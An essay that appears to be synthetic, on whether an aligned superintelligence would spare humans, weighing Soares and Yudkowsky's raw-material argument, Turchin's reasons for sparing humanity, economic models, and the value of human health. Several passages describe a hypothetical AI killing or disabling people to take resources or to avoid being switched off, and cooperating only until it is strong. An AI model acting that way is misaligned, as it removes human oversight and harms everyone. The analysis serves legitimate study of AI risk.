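# Why an aligned superintelligent AI would not treat people as raw material: health, mind, suffering, joy and self-determination as sources of human value

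## The claim that an AI would use people as material, and the terms of the answer

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some researchers who study the dangers of such a system argue that it could kill people without hating them. People depend on sunlight, occupy land and consist of atoms, and an AI that cared nothing for them could put all of these to other uses. The hoped-for alternative is an aligned AI, whose goals fit what humans want or what is good for them. Most people would take it for granted that an aligned AI would not treat people as raw material, but the reason is harder to explain, because what humans want can differ from what is good for them, and because an AI could protect something for several different reasons, some more durable than others.

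### The raw-material argument

Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks why an AI that is indifferent to human beings would not leave them alone. His answer begins with the energy in the biosphere (all living matter on Earth), which animals use when they eat plants and each other. An AI that burned this matter as fuel could think, design or build faster. Even a small gain in speed could matter to an AI with very large ambitions, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that set out earlier could reach more of them.

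Soares argues that an AI that wanted the Sun's energy could surround the Sun with collectors (a Dyson sphere) or take it apart. Earth would then freeze, and everyone would die even if the AI never touched a human body. This is his first answer to the obvious objection that Earth holds very little energy compared with the rest of the solar system, so the AI might as well mine asteroids. *On Eating the Sun*, a January 2025 essay, explains that the Sun in particular would attract an AI because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the physical limits on calculation and memory rise with the energy contained in a computer's mass.

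Soares also argues that the AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere. An indifferent AI would compare the energy in the biosphere with the energy needed to extract it, regardless of the Sun's size.

His last step is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first even though humanity alone was not. *Instrumental Convergence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a rival could force the AI to divide the universe's resources or even destroy it, and that the AI does not control how long it has to prevent this. This is a strong reason to disable people but a weaker one to kill them. The same page allows that the AI might instead become so secure that no later superintelligence could inconvenience it. Soares answers that taking people apart is probably easier than building everything to withstand whatever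 they make next. He is guessing about which is easier, though the guess is not unreasonable.

### How much energy is at stake

Soares gives one figure, an estimate that burning a square metre of biosphere would release about ten times the energy in a day's sunlight on the same area. He gave it from memory and had not redone the calculation for years, but it can be checked against published data.

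Quanta Magazine's *How Humanity Amplified Life's Quest for Energy* (2025) puts incoming sunlight at 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. That is 29 megajoules (MJ) per square metre each day, before the atmosphere reflects or absorbs any of it.

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated that living matter contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, with about 470 billion of it on land. *Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) describes Earth as a battery that photosynthesis slowly charges. According to Schramski's figure, reported in Resilience's *The Earth’s Battery Is Running Low*, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon in living matter hold about 35 zettajoules (35 × 10²¹ joules), or 35 MJ per kilogram of carbon. This factor for converting carbon to energy looks sound. Dry biomass weighs about twice as much as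 the carbon in it, according to *Unveiling patterns in human dominated landscapes*, so a kilogram of dry matter would hold 17.5 MJ, close to the heat released by burning dry wood.

The answer then depends on which square metre we consider. *The Woody Planet* puts close to 80% of all biomass in forests, which cover roughly 40 million square kilometres.

| Where | Carbon in living matter, per m² | Chemical energy, per m² | Equivalent in days of sunlight |
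|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's whole surface | 1.1 kg | 38 MJ | 1.3 |
| All land | 3.2 kg | 111 MJ | 3.8 |
| Forest | about 11 kg | about 380 MJ | about 13 |

Soares's factor of ten is nearly eight times too high for the planet as a whole, less than three times too high for land, and a little low for forest. Counting only the sunlight that reaches the ground, roughly half, would double all three ratios and bring the land figure to between seven and eight. The biomass total is also uncertain by a factor of 1.7. Soares's number therefore holds as an order of magnitude for land, but not as a planetary average. The comparison is also limited because an AI could burn the biosphere only once, while the sunlight keeps coming. All living matter holds about 19 zettajoules, which the planet receives from the Sun in 31 hours.

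Human bodies would provide far less energy. *Assessing the calorific significance of episodes of human cannibalism in the Palaeolithic* lists 143,771 kilocalories of fat and protein in a man of 66 kilograms. That is about 600 MJ, or twenty days of sunlight on one square metre. Eight billion such bodies would yield about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ joules (an overestimate, since many people are children). Earth receives that much energy from sunlight in less than half a minute.

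The share of the Sun's output that Earth intercepts follows from geometry. Earth blocks a disc of radius *R* = 6,371 km, and at Earth's distance, *d* = 149.6 million km, the Sun's light has spread over a whole sphere:

πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in 2.2 billion. At full output the Sun emits the energy of the entire biosphere in some 50 microseconds.

These figures suggest that losing sunlight is a more serious concern than the argument's most famous image, the harvesting of bodies. A mature AI would gain almost nothing from harvesting bodies, and the trouble might well exceed the return, although a young AI still confined to Earth's surface would have more use for fuel and carbon close at hand. An AI that enclosed the Sun would have to give up less than a billionth of the energy it collected to keep Earth lit. A fully indifferent AI would have no reason to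 give up even that much, but whether a real one would care enough to do so is a separate dispute.

### What an AI wants and what is good

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. If it is true, an AI could be far more intelligent than any human and still have no concern for people.

A final goal in this sense is a terminal value, something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something an agent wants because it leads to something else it wants. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, on the same site, illustrates the difference with three deliberately unrealistic AIs: one wants to calculate digits of pi, another wants to fill the universe with diamond, and another wants its reward button to stay pushed. Their terminal values have nothing in common, yet all three would have a use for factories and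 would do better by staying in existence. Soares and Yudkowsky call this overlap instrumental convergence. Because of it, the raw-material argument does not depend on guessing the AI's terminal values, but it does depend on the AI having at least some goals that more resources would always serve. An AI that could fully satisfy its goals with modest resources would have much less reason to take the Sun.

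The page adds that in a well-functioning mind, instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. An AI that kept people alive because they were useful to it would therefore stop once something else was more useful. Lasting protection has to come from the AI's terminal values, or at least from something tied to them more firmly than usefulness is.

So far this concerns only what agents want, not whether those things are good, and ordinary talk of "intrinsic value" blurs the two questions. Christine Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, objected to the usual habit of treating "intrinsic" and "instrumental" as opposites. She argued that the opposite of wanting a thing as a means is wanting it for its own sake, as an end, whereas the opposite of having goodness in itself is getting it from another source. The first contrast is about how people value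 things and the second is about where goodness comes from, so people can value a thing as an end even when its goodness comes from something else. Her example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), is a gorgeously enamelled frying pan, which people may prize for its own sake though its value comes from the part it plays in their lives.

Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the point but corrects it in two ways. First, penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew of it, so things can also *have* value because they are useful, whatever anyone's attitude towards them. Second, a man may cherish his wedding ring because of his marriage, and not for itself or for its effects. Wanting one thing for the sake of another therefore includes more than wanting it as a tool, and this difference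 matters for AI.

The encyclopedia follows tradition in using "intrinsic value" to mean being good for its own sake. For the question about AI, it is safer to use the term in the narrower sense of the goodness a thing has in itself, whether or not any agent wants it.

### Four claims about one person's health

Consider a woman with two healthy kidneys, and an AI with power over her life. Someone who remarks that her health "matters" might mean any of these:

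- Her health is good in itself.
- She wants to be healthy for its own sake.
- The AI wants her to be healthy for its own sake.
- The AI wants her to be healthy because she wants it.

None of them guarantees the others. She might want health as an end even if it isn't good in itself. In a comment on Pakaluk's *Distinguished Distinctions* (2007), Eric Brown reads the Stoics as holding that health is worth valuing as an end but that its value is conditional. She might also be too depressed to care about a body that is still good to have. And the AI might know that her health is good and that she wants it, yet still want the carbon in her body. An intelligent AI can know what people value, but according to the orthogonality thesis, its intelligence does not determine what it wants.

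The two claims about the AI have different implications if she decides to give a kidney to her brother. An AI that values her health for its own sake has a reason to stop the operation, while one that values her health because she does has a reason to help, since she now wants something else more. The second attitude is usually called deference, which means caring about a thing because, and as long as, humans care about it. Deference is more like the man's attitude to his ring than a mechanic's attitude to a spanner, because the AI need not expect any benefit from her health. It would still care about her health if she stopped being useful, but not if she stopped caring about it herself, so it matters what could change her mind.

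The claim that her health is good in itself could mean either that it is good for her or that the world is better for containing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a villain, whose good health is good for him although one might think it bad overall. Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, now holds that everything good must be good for someone, so it makes no sense to call an amount of health good apart from the creatures who have it. She does not conclude that everyone should promote whatever is good for somebody. For example, a steady aim is good for a would-be assassin, but no one is obliged to help him acquire it.

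### Which kinds of alignment include health

Whether an aligned AI values human health by definition depends on what it is aligned *with*. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets of alignment, mostly for the simple case of one person and one AI.

| Target | What the AI does | Does concern for health follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Needs an argument |
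| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Needs an argument |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Needs an argument |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Needs an argument |
| Interests or well-being | What is best for the person, objectively speaking | Yes, if health is part of well-being |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | Depends on the values |

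Aligning an AI with people's instructions protects them least. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and an AI that took orders as literally would look after health only when someone remembered to mention it. There is a fairly good argument that aligning an AI with people's intentions would protect them better. Almost nobody who gives an AI a task means it to kill bystanders on the way, and Gabriel expects an AI that understood intentions to know this. But people can also intend harm or act on bad information.

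Behaviour is an unreliable guide to what people want. People see doctors, but they also smoke, and many different sets of wants would explain the same conduct. Gabriel also notes that behaviour reveals preferences only about choices people actually face. No one has had to choose whether a machine should dismantle the Sun, so an AI that relied only on observed choices would have to extrapolate in a case where a mistake would be fatal. Asking what people would choose if they were rational and fully informed removes some errors, but on David Hume's view of reason, which Gabriel cites, a fully informed person can still choose to harm himself.

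Under all four of these targets, the AI's concern for health is a form of deference that depends on the fact that nearly all people want to stay alive and reasonably well. That fact is solid and would be enough to rule out most uses of people as raw material, but someone still has to supply it as a premise.

Only alignment with well-being comes close to making the statement true by definition. Gabriel observes that the most widespread accounts of well-being list physical health alongside shelter, autonomy, social relationships and similar goods. Other philosophers hold that only pleasant experience or satisfied desire makes a life go well. On their accounts health is only a means, so one would again have to argue that the AI would care about it. If the AI is aligned with moral values, whether it cares about health depends on which values people choose. John Stuart Mill's principle that people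 may do as they wish unless they harm others, for example, would protect a person's health well from other people but not from that person's own choices.

Gabriel's definitions also describe what the AI *does*, and an AI might do the right thing for now while wanting something else. In *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) come closer to what people's safety requires when they ask whether an AI could be caring. By care they mean a standing disposition to act in certain ways across many circumstances, including ones that have not arisen. An AI that values health in this sense would keep protecting it even after gaining the power to do otherwise.

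Health is only one of the things about people that such an AI might value. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, puts health near the top and pleasure and freedom further down, among many others such as knowledge, friendship and beauty. Five possible sources of value bear most directly on whether an AI would leave people alive and whole: physical health; the information that makes up a mind; freedom from suffering; comfort and joy; and self-determination.

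## Whether people would be worth keeping for their usefulness

An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep them if they were useful enough. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, collected around forty arguments for sparing humanity and addressed them to the AI itself, hoping that it would read them early in its development. His claim amounts to an inequality. The AI keeps people only if

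*U* > *A* + *R* − *C*

Here *U* is what the AI gains by keeping people, *A* is the most it could gain by using the same matter, energy and land for something else, *R* is the danger it would escape by getting rid of them, and *C* is the effort and resources the conversion would take. Turchin wants keeping people to be worth more to the AI than getting rid of them at every stage of its development, because a single stage where it is worth less would be enough for the AI to get rid of them.

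The AI measures all four by its own goals, which is why Soares and Yudkowsky think the case fails. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on their book's website, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are symmetrical and people make many symmetrical car wheels, so *U* is above zero. But the AI could rearrange the same atoms into things more symmetrical than people, so *A* is higher. They expect that happy, healthy, free people would also rarely be the most efficient way to achieve truth, beauty or almost any other goal that isn't about people. They haven't proved this, so each reason for keeping people needs checking separately.

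### Labour and trade

Under David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) gives an example with two countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes extra buns and swaps 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, both end up with the same amounts as before, but Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

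People could therefore have something to sell to an AI that did everything better. But trade saves Freedonia only one hour, so Freedonia would do better to seize Sylvania's land if that would save it two. The law assumes that both countries continue to exist, so it cannot show that they will.

Horses, the standard example, could still do useful work after engines arrived, but the work was not always worth the price of their hay. According to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, also by Soares and Yudkowsky, the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, and the horses that remained were either still useful or had owners who liked them. *AGI will not make labor worthless* disputes the comparison, arguing that people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialise. It also predicts that people who own AIs will spend their gains on things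 that other people make. That is a fair reply for an economy in which people own the AIs, but the AI considered here answers to nobody. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* points out that an AI that can make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one has a strong motive to take the energy, and will trade only with people who already have some protection against this.

Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, makes the strongest economic case that an AI would hold back even when people had no such protection. His AI gives human welfare no weight, and no government can punish it. It wants zinc for paperclips, and people have the zinc. If it seizes everything it gets *S* at once, but people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more, so it gets only *s* in each later period. Alternatively, it can tax people and get a moderate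 amount, *T*, in every period. If the AI values the next period's zinc at a fraction *δ* of this period's, it will tax when

*T* / (1 − *δ*) ≥ *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*), which simplifies to *δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, then *δ* must be at least two thirds. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, since it has no natural lifespan, and so to rule like a sensible autocrat. People would do somewhat better if they could flee to a rival AI, because each AI would then have to take less from them to keep them.

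The argument depends on *T* being larger than *s*. That is reasonable if only people can produce the zinc, but an AI that had removed the people could install machines, and *s* would then be whatever the machines produced. If they produced 5 in each period, *δ* would have to be at least 6/5, which is impossible. A more patient AI would then have more reason to remove people, because it gives more weight to the later periods in which the machines outperform them. Thompson replies that the AI's attention would be better spent on harder problems than zinc. But the AI could replace people with simple machines that need little of its attention.

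Thompson also considers an AI with only one chance to steal. People could then produce just enough to live on, and the AI would have to pay in advance if it wanted more, since it can't steal what hasn't been produced. The argument is ingenious, but it leaves out the possibility of clearing people off the land, because the AI in this model can only trade with them, steal from them or ignore them. If the AI needs nothing from people, Thompson suggests they could bribe it to limit the damage it does, but it is hard to see what they would pay with.

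Human labour protects people only while they use fewer resources, including land and sunlight, than the machines that could replace them. That period might be important, because an AI that had just taken control could still depend on human workers. But people's usefulness as workers gives no reason to expect that a mature superintelligence would protect them.

### How useful people would live

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that an AI need not pay people it can force to work. Thompson accepts that his autocrat might own slaves, but argues that a patient autocrat would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and would avoid torture if it lowered output.

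Soares and Yudkowsky's example of chickens shows that being useful does not guarantee good treatment. People have no better way to produce eggs than hens, yet factory farms keep hens in miserable conditions because that is the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers have also bred some meat chickens to grow such large breasts that they cannot walk. An AI that kept people only for their work would have reason to protect their welfare only as far as it affected that work. It might also breed people who needed less, or clone the most productive ones, and it would have no special reason to favor the people now alive. Even this arrangement would end once the AI had a better substitute for people, just as cheap synthetic beef would leave the world with far fewer cows.

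### Variety of viewpoint

A superintelligence might want people around because they think differently from it. Chakrabarti (2025), in an open letter to future AIs, suggests that a few people among billions produce ideas unlike anything before them, and that the rest sustain the civilisation that makes their ideas possible. If so, the AI would have a reason to keep a whole society, not just those few.

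In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, Soares and Yudkowsky point to chess, where a person and an AI together play better than a person alone but worse than the AI alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's diagnosis also often do worse than the AI. Both examples are narrow tasks with right answers, so they are weak evidence about where new ideas come from. Soares and Yudkowsky argue more persuasively that an AI that wanted variety could design minds that differed from each other much more than people do and used less energy. Human variety would then be useful only if the AI could not copy something about it.

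Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, suggests that an AI might find people worth keeping because, without a biological body, it might be unable to reproduce some human experiences. His "insurance" principle holds that higher beings would guard other species in case they lost qualities that they could not recover. If he is right about experience, this reason could outlast every other use for people, since better computers would not remove it. But it would require keeping only some humans alive, and perhaps only some living brain tissue. The experiences would not have to be pleasant, since Van Belle thinks an AI might covet the human capacity for heartbreak. Being valued for a useful trait can also endanger a species, as with rhinoceroses, which Van Belle notes people value for their horns.

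### People as evidence about the past

Turchin suggests that an AI would want to simulate human history because this could help it estimate how often civilisations produce AIs, explain why we see no aliens, and predict what kinds of alien AI it might meet. Living people hold a great deal of information useful for this, and much of it would be almost impossible to reconstruct after they died.

In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that an AI interested in humans could keep preserved brains or a digital file instead of living people. They do not see a happy ending in the most plausible story they know of humanity outliving such an AI, in which distant aliens buy a copy of the records and run digital humans for their own purposes.

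Turchin's own estimates show why an AI would prefer records:

| What the AI keeps | Matter it must set aside |
|---|---|
| The whole Earth | 6 × 10²¹ tonnes |
| Everyone, in space habitats | about 10¹¹ tonnes |
| A small group, in one space base | a few thousand tonnes |
| Information about humanity | a few milligrams |

These are rough guesses. The habitats, for example, allow ten tonnes per person, whereas by Turchin's figures the International Space Station needs fifty. But the rows differ so much that better numbers would hardly matter. An AI that wanted only evidence would choose the last row as soon as it could read the information out of people's brains, and until then it could freeze them. Turchin asks the AI, as a last resort, to freeze or scan the brains of any people it must kill so that it can rebuild them later. What such a record would preserve of a person is a separate question,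 but historical curiosity gives the AI no reason to let anyone go on living.

### Keeping options open

An AI might spare people because it does not yet know what it will want. Turchin argues that this uncertainty should decide an otherwise even case, since the AI could still kill people later but might be unable to bring them back. Chakrabarti adds that resurrecting humanity could take more resources than preserving it, and that resurrected people would have less reason to trust the AI.

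The argument is sound but incomplete, because an AI that leaves Earth alone forgoes whatever else it could do with the planet. The value of keeping an option open is only the probability of using it multiplied by the benefit it would then bring, and a small breeding population or a good set of records would keep most of that value with a tiny fraction of the resources. As a fallback, Chakrabarti asks that an AI determined to destroy the biosphere first make sure that it can restore it. An AI that could do so would no longer have this kind of reason to wait.

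### Testers, aliens and successors

The AI might also worry about how others would treat it. Turchin argues that it could not be sure its world was real. A civilisation with an aligned AI might run simulations of unaligned ones to see whether they killed people, an idea he traces to a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson. Suppose that the AI puts the probability of such a test at *p*, that passing would earn it *G*, and that sparing people in the real world would cost it *A*. It should spare them if

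*pG* > (1 − *p*)*A*

If *G* is ten times *A*, any probability above one in eleven is enough. Turchin thinks the AI should put the chance that it is in a simulation above one half, if it accepts Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated minds like ours may greatly outnumber unsimulated ones.

However, *p* is only the chance of being in a simulation whose owners reward kindness to people with something the AI wants. The owners might be studying something else, or might reward the opposite. Turchin answers that these possibilities don't cancel out, because the AI can always kill people later. This helps a little, but the AI would still have to guess the wishes of owners it has never met. He also expects testers to concentrate on young AIs, which are simpler to simulate, so the AI's worry about being in a simulation should fade as it expands without interruption.

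If the AI took seriously the possibility that it was being tested, it would have a reason to look after people's welfare as well as preserve them, since testers who cared about people would presumably not want them frozen. Aliens could give it a similar reason. Chakrabarti suggests they might judge the AI by how it treated humanity, and might be able to tell survivors from later copies. In both cases, people's protection depends on the AI's guess about how much someone else cares about them.

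Van Belle coins the word "recurprocity" for the principle that an AI which treats weaker beings well can hope for similar treatment from a stronger AI that comes after it. This is one of eight principles he proposes for sentient superintelligences. He gives it a high confidence rating, but he calls his ratings subjective and tentative and says that no empirical evidence supports the list. He also assumes that the AI has moral beliefs and acts on them, whereas the AI in the raw-material argument is indifferent.

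Without such beliefs, the AI would need some reason to think that its conduct could influence its successor's. Chakrabarti's reason is that the speed of light limits an AI's control over agents it has sent far away, and their goals might drift. The AI could therefore spare its own makers to try to establish a norm against destroying one's makers. But it would usually do better to design agents that wanted to protect it. Its example would matter only if that design failed and the resulting agent cared about precedent.

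Van Belle's other principles don't settle the matter either. He has high confidence that an AI would put its own needs before those of less sentient beings, and low confidence that it would favour its creators. He models recurprocity on the golden rule, which he notes many religions teach, but people who grew up with that rule still built the chicken farms.

### How the answer changes as the AI's technology improves

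Turchin expects that an AI would still have reason to keep people as it grows. He calculates that habitats for everyone would take less than 10⁻¹¹ of the easily available matter in the solar system, and he thinks it safe to say that people would be worth 1% of all the AI's resources. If both figures were right, the AI would keep people. But he gives no calculation for the 1%, and elsewhere he calls people's usefulness small and speculative.

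An AI that did not care about people would not spare them just because doing so took few of its resources. Yudkowsky compares paying an AI to keep sunlight reaching Earth with trying to get $77 from Bernard Arnault, a businessman with $170 billion, by selling him a biscuit. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at more than $77, he would not pay that much if he could buy the same one for less elsewhere.

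Early on, the AI would rely on human power stations, factories and repair crews, so *U* would be high. It would have few means of converting anything, so *C* would be high too. Unfortunately, *R* would also be at its highest, because people could still switch the AI off, which Turchin reckons would be a billion times worse for it than going without human atoms. He advises such an AI to cooperate, since attempting mass killing would provoke resistance, whereas it could sell people treatments for ageing while it made itself indestructible. This is probably good advice for a weak AI, but it applies only until the AI is strong.

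Once it had its own industry, the AI would no longer need human workers, and it could replace witnesses with records. People would also no longer threaten it, which removes one motive for killing them. But turning them into raw material would now take little effort, and the AI would want material for its first large projects. Turchin estimates that Earth contains about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, and he admits that even a benevolent AI might be in a hurry to use it. He hopes that Earth's gravity would make asteroids an easier source. That might well delay Earth's destruction, but an AI that always had a use for more matter would eventually use Earth too.

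An AI that had spread across the galaxy would gain little by using one planet, but it would still gain something. Its only remaining reasons to spare the planet would be the chance that it could not copy some human experience and the chance that someone powerful was watching. Turchin estimates a roughly 1% chance that his message, or a more sophisticated one, would make an unsafe AI safer.

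## Physical health

If being useful to an AI protects people only until it has a better option, lasting protection requires an AI that values something about people for its own sake. The living body is a natural first candidate. An AI that wanted human bodies to stay alive and working would have a direct reason not to burn them as fuel, and a reason to keep Earth warm enough for them.

### The body's own goals

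Most proposals for aligning an AI have it learn what people want from what they say and choose. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller thinks this leaves out most of the body. His Effective Altruism Forum essay starts from the point that biologists already analyse bodies in terms of goals, and explain those goals by how they promote survival and reproduction. *Embodied cognition is a hot topic in cognitive science*, a later post, quotes this point and asks whether AI safety researchers have overlooked the essay.

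Miller compares the body to a thermostat, which in an engineer's sense has the goal of keeping a house within a range of temperatures, without needing feelings. The body keeps its own temperature, blood sugar and acidity within narrow ranges, so it has goals in the same sense, which Miller calls embodied values. People cannot identify most of these values by introspection, just as they could not learn anatomy without dissecting corpses. An AI trained on stated preferences could therefore miss them, especially in babies and patients in a coma, who cannot state any preferences. Stated preferences can also conflict with embodied values. A girl with anorexia may insist that she shouldn't eat today while her blood chemistry drifts towards a level that could stop her heart.

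A tumour also has goals in the sense that a thermostat does, since its cells resist the body's defences and spread. Miller wants an AI to side with the defences, which is clearly right, but the comparison with a thermostat cannot explain why. The explanation has to start from caring about the whole person, whose organs' goals matter because they serve her.

An AI also may not need to learn these goals as *values*. A woman who wants to live needs the potassium in her blood to stay within range, whether or not she has heard of potassium, and an AI that knew physiology could work this out from her wish to live. Miller's practical warning is sound for a self-driving car or a surgical robot, which could injure people through ignorance of their bodies, but a superintelligence would probably not be so ignorant. People like the girl with anorexia are harder cases, though an AI could still consider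 what she would want if she were well. Embodied values would change the AI's conduct only where a person's body needed something the person would not want even when healthy and informed, which is probably rare.

### Where good and bad come from

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nothing was good or bad for anything until there were living things. A river that dries up does nothing to refill itself, whereas a thirsty animal goes looking for water. The difference is that an organism has to keep producing its own parts, a process biologists call autopoiesis. It must take in food and energy and get rid of waste, and if the process stops, it dies. Heylighen calls this condition precarious. Whatever helps the process is good for the organism, whatever threatens it is bad, and he thinks this distinction is the origin of all value.

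Organisms that had to learn from fatal mistakes would not last long, so evolution equipped them with what the psychologist Donald Campbell called vicarious selectors. These are internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it can kill. An animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, and the taste stands in for the poison. The simplest selector is a cell's membrane, which admits some molecules and keeps out others. Later ones include pain, then the ability to imagine the pain of stepping into a thorn bush, and eventually social norms. They never add up to a single score. (Heylighen also uses this account to argue that language models have no drives of their own, which is a separate dispute.)

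Heylighen's account plausibly explains why creatures value things at all, but it doesn't show that the body's health is valuable in itself. Cholera bacteria also produce themselves, and a human gut is good for them in Heylighen's sense, but that gives a doctor no reason to spare them.

Heylighen also traces selfishness and the drive for dominance to natural selection. If a value were worth having because it once helped bodies survive, the urge to conquer one's neighbours would be worth having too. Philosophers more often treat the evolutionary origin of our values as a reason to doubt them. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines what these "debunking" arguments mean for AI alignment. Even if we don't accept them, how a value evolved does not settle whether it is worth having.

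Even if every human value began as a means of keeping the body alive, people today need not want to keep the body alive for its own sake. People evolved a taste for sweetness because sweet foods were usually nourishing, but those who enjoy sweetness want the taste, and many would be glad to have it without the calories.

### What health is

A definition of health would help clarify what an AI that valued it would be valuing. *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (Boorse, 1977) defines health as the absence of disease, and disease as a failure of normal function. A part's normal function is whatever it typically contributes to survival and reproduction. A person is healthy when every internal part is ready to do its job on the usual occasions, with at least the efficiency typical of people of the same age and sex. By this definition, haemophilia is a disease because human blood normally clots,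 but being unable to regrow a leg is not, because no human can.

On Boorse's account, calling a condition a disease is not a judgment about whether it is bad. Cowpox could save someone's life in a smallpox epidemic, and short sight could keep a man out of the infantry, but both are still diseases. Being short may trouble someone more than a mild allergy would, but it isn't a disease. Boorse concludes that science can discover what health is, but that how far to pursue it is a question about values.

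Hausman (2014) considers Boorse's theory close to the truth. Its weakest point is the choice of comparison group. *On the Limits of Kingma’s Critique of Boorse’s Bio-Statistical Theory* discusses Elselijn Kingma's objection that this choice has no empirical basis. If we compare people with others of their age, for instance, much of the decline that comes with ageing counts as healthy, and Boorse admits that some medical texts disagree with him about this. An AI that adopted his definition would cure a young man's failing heart but might have no reason to treat the ordinary weakening of an old man's heart.

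The philosopher Martha Nussbaum treats health as valuable. Her list of central capabilities, which the Civil Service College's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* reproduces, includes being able to have good health and to be adequately nourished. The words "being able to" matter because Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, says that a decent society should give people opportunities and let them decide whether to use them. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally thin, but only the person fasting could have eaten. An AI that adopted her view would make food and medicine available to everyone and would let people refuse them. Nussbaum also asks what *each* person is able to do, so the AI could not make up for one person's lost health by improving someone else's.

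Hausman thinks health matters because of what it affects, which includes more than well-being (how well a life goes for the person living it). In *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease*, Hausman (2012) is replying to the philosopher John Broome, who holds that the value of health is its contribution to well-being. A young man too ill to join the fight against an invading army may be better off for it, but his illness still stopped him from doing something he cared deeply about. In *Valuing Health*, Hausman (2015) concludes that the public value of a state of health depends on how far it limits people's activities and how much suffering it causes.

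None of the three says that a working kidney is good apart from what it does for someone. Nussbaum comes closest, but she values the opportunity to be healthy and lets each person decide whether to use it.

### Putting a number on health

An AI that had to choose between treatments would need a way to compare them. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's state of health. Full health has a weight of 1 and death a weight of 0. Questionnaires describe the states in between. *Development of the multi-attribute Adolescent Health Utility Measure (AHUM)*, for example, lists six levels of pain and four levels of difficulty with eating, dressing, bathing and using the toilet.

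The weights come from people's preferences. Suppose a survey asks people to imagine ten years with paraplegia, and on average they consider this as good as seven years in full health. The weight is then 0.7. A woman with paraplegia who has thirty years to live can expect 30 × 0.7 = 21 QALYs, and a cure would add nine.

The people who answer such surveys are usually members of the general public, most of whom have never had the condition. The rationale is that they pay for the health service, so it should follow their preferences. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, point out that respondents may misjudge how well they would adapt to a disability, and that their answers may discriminate unfairly against disabled people. If people with paraplegia answered instead, they might give a weight of 0.9. (Both weights are invented for illustration.)

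| Who sets the weight | Weight | Curing her paraplegia adds | Saving her life adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 0.7 | 9 QALYs | 21 QALYs |
| People with paraplegia | 0.9 | 3 QALYs | 27 QALYs |

Saving someone of the same age in full health would add 30 QALYs. The higher weight raises the value of saving the woman's life but lowers the value of curing her paraplegia. Most people would say both that her life is worth as much as anyone's and that a cure would be very valuable, but no single weight can reflect both judgements. An AI that maximised QALYs would need a separate rule of fairness, which Broome also thinks health policy needs. Rogowski and John note that the German health system refuses to use cost per QALY as its only criterion.

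There is a further problem in giving a state of health one weight everywhere. Broome observes that blindness is less bad for someone with access to the internet, and asthma less bad for someone with good housing. One of the solutions Hausman considers is to take an average over circumstances:

*V*(*h*) = Σ *fᵢvᵢ*(*h*)

Here *vᵢ*(*h*) is the value of health state *h* in circumstances *i*, and *fᵢ* is how often those circumstances occur. If paraplegia is worth 0.8 in towns with ramps and 0.6 in towns without, and half of the people who have it live in each, the average is 0.7. An AI could raise this to 0.8 by building ramps everywhere, which would improve these people's lives without improving their health.

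### Adapting to a disability

Many people adapt successfully to serious disabilities such as paraplegia, and Hausman notes that their well-being improves as they do. But he doubts that anyone can measure well-being in the way science and policy would require. In *Is Well-being Measurable after All?*, Alexandrova replies that he relies on a demanding conception of well-being and a pessimistic view of existing measures, neither of which justifies so much doubt.

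People also disagree about what it means when someone with a serious disability rates her life highly. Her rating may show that her life really is going well and that outsiders lack imagination, or it may reflect lower expectations. Rogowski and John give the example of poor people who have grown used to toothache and no longer expect anyone to treat it. They should still be treated, even though they don't complain.

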